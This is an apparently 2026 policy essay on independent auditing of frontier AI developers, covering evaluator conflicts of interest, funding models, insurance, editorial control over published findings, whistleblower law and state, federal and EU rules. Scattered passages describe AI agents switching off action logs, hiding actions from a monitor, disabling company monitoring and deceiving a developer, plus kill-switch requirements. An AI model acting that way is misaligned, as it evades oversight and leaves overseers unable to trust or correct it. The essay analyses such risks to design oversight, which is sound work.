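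METR is weakest on personal independence. It discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also criticised METR.

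These ties do not prove bias. METR publicly reported that Anthropic had failed to support an important safety claim, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. But outsiders can't know what else a less connected evaluator would have reported, and METR's policy of disclosing conflicts only alerts them to the possibility of bias.

Donors can have interests too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* identifies Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board. The article concedes that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply friendly. Tallinn is also the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR.

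#### Paid evaluators

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts developers' money. Its *Support Us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's hard mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding and access only after OpenAI had announced a record score in December 2024, and then admitted that it should have been more open. No one showed that the funding had distorted the score, but many people trusted the score less.

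Commercial firms depend on fees. Accenture has a joint programme with Anthropic, so a harsh finding by its Faculty business could cost it far more than one contract. The White House accord calls for outside assessors but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. A firm could therefore assess controls that it helped a developer to design. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but her reading of the accord is correct.

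Evaluators who refuse fees can be limited by hiring as well as by money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Developers compete for the same people and can offer them shares.

### California's conflict rules

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, is the first state law on who may audit AI. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor must register with the state and may not:

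- carry out an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected" to impair its independence;
- evaluate a system or process that it designed, built or ran for the auditee;
- assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the auditee in the previous 12 months.

The law separately requires the audit team to have the necessary skills between them. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's code instead.

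The first rule is broad enough to cover some personal ties. It would probably disqualify a firm with a billion-dollar partnership with the auditee, and it might disqualify an evaluator who lived with one of the auditee's managers. But AB 1405 also provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a forbidden interest, so a developer can still choose its auditor, pay it and rehire it every year.

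Legislators also weakened the limit on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. Earlier drafts would have barred this for 12 months after the audit, and the California State Assembly described committee amendments in 2025 that restricted such moves further. The final law only bars people working on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the developer while the audit lasts. An auditor could therefore join the developer a month after signing a favourable report, as long as they had not discussed the job before the audit ended.

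The ban on unregistered auditors begins in 2029, though Mondaq reports that an executive order moves the register's opening up to 2027. Auditors seeking the state's higher credential, as Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs), will have to report any funding sources that are relevant to their independence. AB 1405 does not require developers to be audited, and it does not cover embedded evaluators whose work is voluntary.

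### Other ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The developer | The developer | Lenient auditors get more work |
| Pooled fund | An independent nonprofit | Developers and donors, jointly | Developers withhold money or influence the fund |
| Levy with assigned auditors | A regulator | Developers, through a compulsory charge | Too few auditors are free of ties, or the regulator favours the industry |
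| Government auditors | A public agency, which uses its own staff | Taxpayers | The government also buys or promotes the models, or cannot hire experts |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Developers, through premiums | Insurers misjudge the risk or refuse to cover it |

#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In mid-2025 that would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company. Even the lower figure would probably pay for a year's audit at the highest assurance level. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would choose and pay the assessors. It would also move assessors between companies after a set period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

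Koivula and Tlaie's model is TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. It began when business owners founded an association to inspect boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. A factory owner whose boiler exploded lost the factory, but much of the harm from an AI model could fall on strangers, so developers would have less reason to keep paying for strict inspections. They could also stop contributing after an embarrassing report, unless a contract or a law prevented it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest could start the fund, consists of the companies that would be assessed.

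#### A levy with assigned auditors

A compulsory levy would remove the developers' power to withhold money. A regulator would charge every frontier developer, assign each one an auditor for perhaps three years and pay the auditor a fixed fee. The regulator would also have a second team repeat part of the audit. A developer could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest or a security risk, but could not choose the replacement.

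This is the closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform and has the best evidence, but it needs a legislature to pass it and a regulator that wants accurate reports. In Gujarat, the regulator had joined the experiment voluntarily and was already punishing the worst polluters. An industry-friendly regulator could always assign the most lenient auditors unless the law required random assignment. Auditors would still be scarce, but guaranteed, well-paid work would encourage new ones to enter the field.

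#### Government auditors

A public agency could send its own examiners, as bank supervisors do. They would have no fees or clients to lose. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit people able to test leading models. But public inspection can also fail. Gujarat's High Court created the private audit scheme in 1996 because the state's own inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits.

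A government that buys or promotes AI models also has a conflict of interest, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Inspectors would need protection from dismissal and a budget that the executive could not easily cut. Otherwise a minister could put the same pressure on them as a client can put on a paid auditor.

### Insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, criticises proposals for competing private verifiers, which developers would typically choose and pay. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk would have its own capital at stake.

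#### The case for it

Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover and the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, so the insurer expects to lose an average of $100 million a year. If a $5 million audit reveals a fault whose repair would halve the chance of a claim, the audit and repair save the insurer an average of $50 million a year. The insurer can require the repair as a condition of cover, or charge a higher premium until the developer completes it. Because the insurer may have to pay out $10 billion if it overlooks the fault, it has more reason to look carefully than an auditor who wants to please a client and risks some embarrassment.

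LawAI also argues that insurers can have more reason to prevent harm than their customers. A fireproof house protects the houses next door, but its owner gets no reward for that and so spends too little on fireproofing. A company that insures the whole street saves money when a fire doesn't spread. An insurer that covered several AI developers could likewise gain from safety research that no single developer would pay for.

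Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related idea, that developers who shared liability for one another's catastrophes might set up mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have, and monitor each other. Rival developers are among the few organisations that could judge a frontier model competently, but they would also learn each other's secrets and might agree on rules that suited them all.

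#### The objections

Insurers may refuse to take part. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on frontier development.

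Insurers may also lack the information to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they can't see which models their customers use, how customers govern those models or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and its insurers learned to price risk without finding a way to verify that customers were reducing it. That argument mainly concerns the many businesses that use AI, whereas an insurer with five developers as clients could refuse to cover any that would not open its records. But insurers compete for clients, and one that asked fewer questions could win business for years before a disaster revealed its mistake.

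An insurer can misjudge risk even when its own capital is at stake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, AIG sold protection against losses on collateralised debt obligations that the rating agencies had judged very safe. The US government had to rescue it with an $85 billion loan.

The liability an insurer covers may be too narrow. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that, under current US law, a victim generally has to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few such precautions exist in a new field, so many victims would lose their cases and the insurer would owe nothing. Compulsory insurance would work much better if legislators also made developers liable for harm without proof of negligence.

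An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. In the example above, halving a 1% chance of disaster is worth $50 million a year to an insurer with $10 billion at stake. If the disaster would cost the public $500 billion, the same improvement is worth $2.5 billion a year to everyone else. The insurer would refuse to pay $100 million for a safeguard that the public should want even at $2 billion.

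Two proposals aim to extend cover to losses on this scale. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require developers to issue. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. They would want evidence about the developer's safety before buying, though they too would care only about the amount they had invested. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, according to its risk, and the fees would help fund research on modelling and reducing the danger. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, roughly the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. This is easy to measure, but a careful developer and a careless one would pay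 the same for runs of equal size unless the government also examined their safeguards.

All of these schemes need someone who can test the models. An insurer or a bond investor would probably hire from the same small group that developers use now, but it would have a reason to choose a strict evaluator.

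## Who controls what evaluators publish

Even a strict, independent evaluator can tell the public little if the developer decides what goes into the published report. Editorial control is a developer's power to approve, change or block what an evaluator publishes. People arguing about it often fail to distinguish four powers: correcting facts, redacting dangerous or secret details, approving the text, and blocking publication. These differ greatly in how much information they can keep from the reader.

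### One finding under four powers

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent that a developer's staff already use. The developer relies on a log of the agent's actions to catch misconduct, and it claimed in its safety case that the agent cannot switch the log off. In 12 of 400 trials, the agent switches the log off.

| What the developer does | What the public report contains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "The agent switched off its log in 12 of 400 trials, using a command we describe below. The safety case is wrong on this point." |
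| Corrects a fact | The same text with "10 of 400", because the developer has shown that a server failure stopped the log in two trials |
| Redacts a detail | "The agent switched off its log in 10 of 400 trials, using [removed]. The safety case is wrong on this point." |
| Approves the text | "In rare cases the log was incomplete. The developer is improving it." |
| Blocks publication | Nothing |

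Corrections from the company improve the report, as long as the evaluator judges whether the company's evidence is good. A columnist in Financial Express would let companies challenge errors and supply evidence, but not suppress a finding by disputing its wording.

Removing the command stops people from copying the trick, but it also stops other researchers from checking the result. Redacting the numbers does more damage, since "some trials" could mean one or 300. Even if every word of the approved version were true, readers would not learn that the agent caused the gaps or that the safety case was wrong. Blocking the report leaves the safety case as the only public account. A long delay can have nearly the same effect, because the company may have replaced the agent by the time the report appears.

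These powers can merge when a contract defines confidential information broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. One required written approval before any publication. It also counted the evaluator's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information, along with anything the evaluator learned from a model that was still unreleased on the planned publication date. Under that definition, a right to redact confidential information would allow the company to remove an entire finding. A result about a model that OpenAI used only internally would stay confidential for as long as the model remained unreleased. Another excerpt let researchers publish results from publicly released models without approval.

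OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it named reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such reviews. But outsiders can't tell whether it blocked other reports, and the first agreement also made its own terms confidential.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 both leading developers seemed to give up this kind of control. Amodei called for evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", but that companies should still be able to protect sensitive information. In a public letter, evaluators listed control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as their minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural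 networks behind modern AI.

In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, Reuters reported that month, citing two people familiar with the talks. To prevent leaks to rivals, negotiators had also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. Reuters had seen a contract that required an evaluator to get the developer's consent before publishing confidential information. Technology companies routinely impose such terms on contractors, but an AI evaluator also depends on the developer for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost".

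Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic kept the right to comment on and approve reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

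Neither reply flatly contradicts the Reuters report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI, in its denial, did not say how broadly it would define confidential information. But the sources were anonymous, and one person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8. Reuters probably reported an opening position rather than final terms.

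### The terms they settled on

Under its October agreement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, according to Clubic, so it cannot add a category after reading a draft. METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing what was redacted. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier have the same right to object, CNA reports. Newcomers in the lowest tier have the least freedom to publish and probably the least bargaining power.

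OpenAI's terms varied between projects, even with the same evaluators in the same summer. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, but Wijk and colleagues could state at the top of their report whether the redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let the investigators publish 30, so they paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets.

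METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter terms for their test of OpenAI's monitoring system, which overlapped with that inquiry. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary still included serious findings, such as a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

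Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI is more detailed. Apollo will publish two reports, each covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not answer. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how a removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

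Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before it publishes what employees say. The rule is reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, but it gives the company a say over testimony about its own conduct. Apollo's main protection is that it can report a refusal to confirm and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In the invented case, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers had known about the faulty log for months. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, readers might learn only that Apollo could not publish some staff evidence about the log.

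The right to describe limits mattered within weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving his team the access it had promised. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Publishing that statement would at least stop OpenAI from presenting the audit as a clean report.

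Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders have no other way to examine those models.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, sets out the competing accounts.

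Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's account did not involve evaluators. She wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, although she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get IT staff to remove her access.

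OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company gave no further details, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

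The two sides agree that contact with outside safety groups played some part. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal passage in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with such a group. The sides disagree about whether the sharing was improper and whether it was the real reason for the firings. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the question, and an employer may have legal reasons to keep such evidence private.

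In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Without clear rules, a cautious engineer will assume it is safest to give evaluators short answers.

#### Why auditors need staff to talk

A company's documents rarely show what it chose to leave out, but an engineer can tell an auditor that a test failed twice before the version in the file, that one team runs without the log, or that there is a folder nobody has mentioned. The auditor can then look for the evidence. Korbak's former job shows the difficulty, because the person best placed to help investigators also handled his employer's secrets every day.

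Apollo's terms make it harder for OpenAI employees to speak candidly. Apollo can only suggest which employees to question, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Formal conversations must be on record, and Apollo works on OpenAI's computers. An employee could reasonably suspect that a manager will find out who said what.

#### Whistleblower protection

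California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a danger, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting it. It covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for other reasons.

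The weak point is that SB 53 protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It does not mention private evaluators, so it would not cover anything Korbak told METR, although his warnings to managers might qualify if he could meet the test of danger. The general whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois also mainly protect reports to managers and public bodies. Legislators could add auditors to the list of protected recipients, at least for answers to questions within an audit's scope.

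### Ways of settling disputes over secrecy

Companies have real secrets, so evaluators need a procedure for disputes with the developer over them. In the simplest procedure, the evaluator discloses that it removed something at the developer's request and explains how the removal affects the conclusion. For the invented finding, the notice might read: "We removed the command at the developer's request. Our conclusion stands, but other researchers cannot test it." Stating only that redactions exist is much less useful, because readers can't tell whether the missing words were a trade secret or the finding itself.

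Readers can learn from a notice that evidence was removed, and from an evaluator's public disagreement that a demand was unreasonable. Neither reveals anything about records the evaluator never saw. Both also depend on the evaluator's candour, and concern for future cooperation can affect that, as Wijk and colleagues admitted of their own report.

A third party with security clearance could read both versions and rule on each cut. The columnist in Financial Express proposes a reviewer with security expertise, and American judges do something similar when they privately read documents that an agency has refused to release. This reviewer could decide that the command should stay secret but "10 of 400" should not. METR played a milder version of this role in 2025, when it read the redacted passages of Anthropic's own sabotage report and concluded that the cuts were justified on balance and accurately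 marked.

A referee who rules only on redactions will miss anything the writer left out from the start. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. The referee would also have to be independent, which is difficult if the developer appoints one from the few people who understand the subject.

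Under a third arrangement, the evaluator sends the full report to a regulator and publishes a summary. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI follows this pattern for developers' own safety reports. California's SB 53 requires less. A developer may redact the documents it has to publish, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

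If evaluators file their findings directly with the state, a developer can no longer hide one from officials by blocking publication or softening the text, because officials can compare the filed version with the published one. Officials still won't learn what an employee was afraid to mention, and the public may not know about a problem that officials know well. American bank examiners, for example, keep their findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, which its depositors learned about from the Federal Reserve's review the following month.

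## Authority: what happens after a bad finding

Authority is what an overseer can make happen after a finding. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors warned it about many of its problems but did not force it to fix them in time. An AI auditor could end up in the same position.

### A scale of authority

Six things can follow a bad finding, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Publication: customers, investors and voters learn of the finding and may react.
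2. Report to a regulator: an official with legal powers learns of it and decides whether to use them.
3. Required remedy: the developer has to fix the problem by a set date, and someone checks the repair.
4. Fine: the developer pays the state.
5. Civil liability: a court makes the developer compensate people it harmed or give up profits from misconduct.
6. Power to stop: an official or a judge can halt the training, internal use or release of a model.

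The ranking is approximate. A damaging news story can cost a company more than a $1 million fine, and an order to fix a problem has little effect if nobody can punish a refusal. Some overseers also hold a strong power without the weaker ones. For instance, a judge can block a release but cannot go looking for dangerous models.

Auditors can rarely do more than publish or report their findings. Agencies and courts hold the other powers, so an audit works only if its findings reach someone able and willing to act on them.

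### Federal promises

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee receives the auditor's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or send them to the government, and it sets no penalty for breaking the promises. The committee could require a remedy, but its members answer to the company, so the accord gives the public no authority.

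The December meeting added dates but no sanctions. By December 31 each company is to hire its auditor and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment and keep them out of systems they should not enter. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, CNA reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The six companies could therefore hire six auditors who check six different things. Other developers are outside the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the signing but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

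The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might later make sense. For now the administration prefers what the president called "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On October 4 he announced a federal task force that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

An earlier executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), deals mainly with cyberattacks. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary,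 and the order does not require developers to obtain a licence or approval. If officials found that a model was dangerous, the order would give them no power to delay its release.

The details of the testing programme are secret. The White House discussed them with the leading AI companies in early August, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They feared that early access would give officials the power to restrict what the public can use, and that rules known only to the largest companies would favour those companies. The order grants no power to restrict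 a model, but outsiders can't check whether the framework creates pressure with the same effect.

### State laws

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same pattern, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to a comparison in Mondaq (2026).

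Neither state requires an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that these laws generally rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. The laws name no official body to receive an outside evaluator's bad finding. Such a finding could lead to a fine only if it reached the attorney general and showed that the company had broken its framework or misled the public.

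California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited. If a developer commissions an audit, the auditor's report must cover any deficiencies, ways to fix them, and whether the developer followed its own safety standards. The report goes to the developer, and the auditor must keep a copy for at least ten years. The state can discipline auditors who break the rules, but the laws do not require developers to act on an audit's findings.

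Nine days later Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which could lead to much stronger authority. According to Mondaq, it told the state's Government Operations Agency to report by November 16 on four ideas: state-approved verifiers stationed inside frontier laboratories, independent checks of developers' frameworks and risk assessments, mandatory reports when a company loses control of a model, and a "kill switch" verified by the government.

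A kill switch would have to let staff stop every running copy of the model, cancel the passwords it could use and prevent other software from restarting it. It would not work on a stolen copy. A verifier could test the switch in a surprise drill and look for copies still running. The switch would also have to run on systems the model could not reach, since agents at OpenAI have already disabled some of the company's monitoring.

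Verifying a kill switch proves only that a company can stop its model. Someone still needs the legal power to make the company use it, and the governor's order calls for recommendations but does not grant that power.

#### Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the only state law that requires audits. All frontier developers must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about new models. From January 1, 2028, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, along with other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can limit their notes and copies. Similar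 limits kept METR's investigators from checking parts of their text after they left OpenAI.

The auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials may ask for the report, but the developer can redact that copy too. Redactions must protect something specific, such as trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the developer must explain them as far as it safely can.

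According to Hunton (2026), only the attorney general, not victims, can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applied the same penalties to a developer that broke its own framework.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could have disputed.

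### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the federal government the power to stop a model and would displace state laws on the same subjects. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Scott Franklin (R-FL) proposed the bill on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan (D-MA) among its first cosponsors.

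Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. This test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which Illinois's revenue test would miss. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor would also have the right to question staff and examine systems. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

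A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge both whether the developer had followed its own rules and whether its safeguards were good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit or delay what officials saw. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much of the public version, the department could compare it with the original.

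#### Between a report and an emergency

Within 14 days of a bad report, the developer would have to tell the verifier how it was responding to the recommended fixes. The verifier would have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill would penalize failures such as withholding access or not filing a response, but it contains no clear penalty for filing an inadequate one. A developer might therefore reject a recommendation, receive a critical opinion, file its response and the opinion on time, and face no fine. Officials could apply some indirect pressure by raising the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which developers would have to follow.

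Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification and supports the bill, sees the same weakness. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

#### Emergency orders

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new written finding each time. Both kinds of order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

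Courts could review a final order, but they could do little about a provisional one unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, which the secretary or an officer the secretary chose would conduct. Acting this quickly makes sense if the danger is real, but a secretary could also use the power against a company that had offended the administration. The bill reduces that risk by requiring written reasons and notice to Congress within three days, and by making the procedure the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophe. That last provision would not have stopped the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which rested on other grounds.

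In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said lawmakers might combine the bill with others for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass it by early January, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next session. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies but have not agreed on how Congress should handle AI.

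### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already gives officials most of the powers on the scale. It covers any company that offers general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

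These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents, examine a model directly or through outside experts, and request specific safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual revenue were $68 billion, four times its latest quarter, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

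The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. They send the AI Office a report on each of these models, with any available evaluators' reports attached. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

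### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | Is an audit compulsory? | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No, but promised | Independent board committee | None | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadlines December 31, 2026 |
| June executive order | Developers that volunteer | No; voluntary government testing | Federal agencies | None | June 2, 2026 |
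| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | No audit report; incident reports go to the state | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | The client | For auditors, removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Signed September 9, 2026; unregistered audits banned from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | No audit report; incident reports go to the state | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
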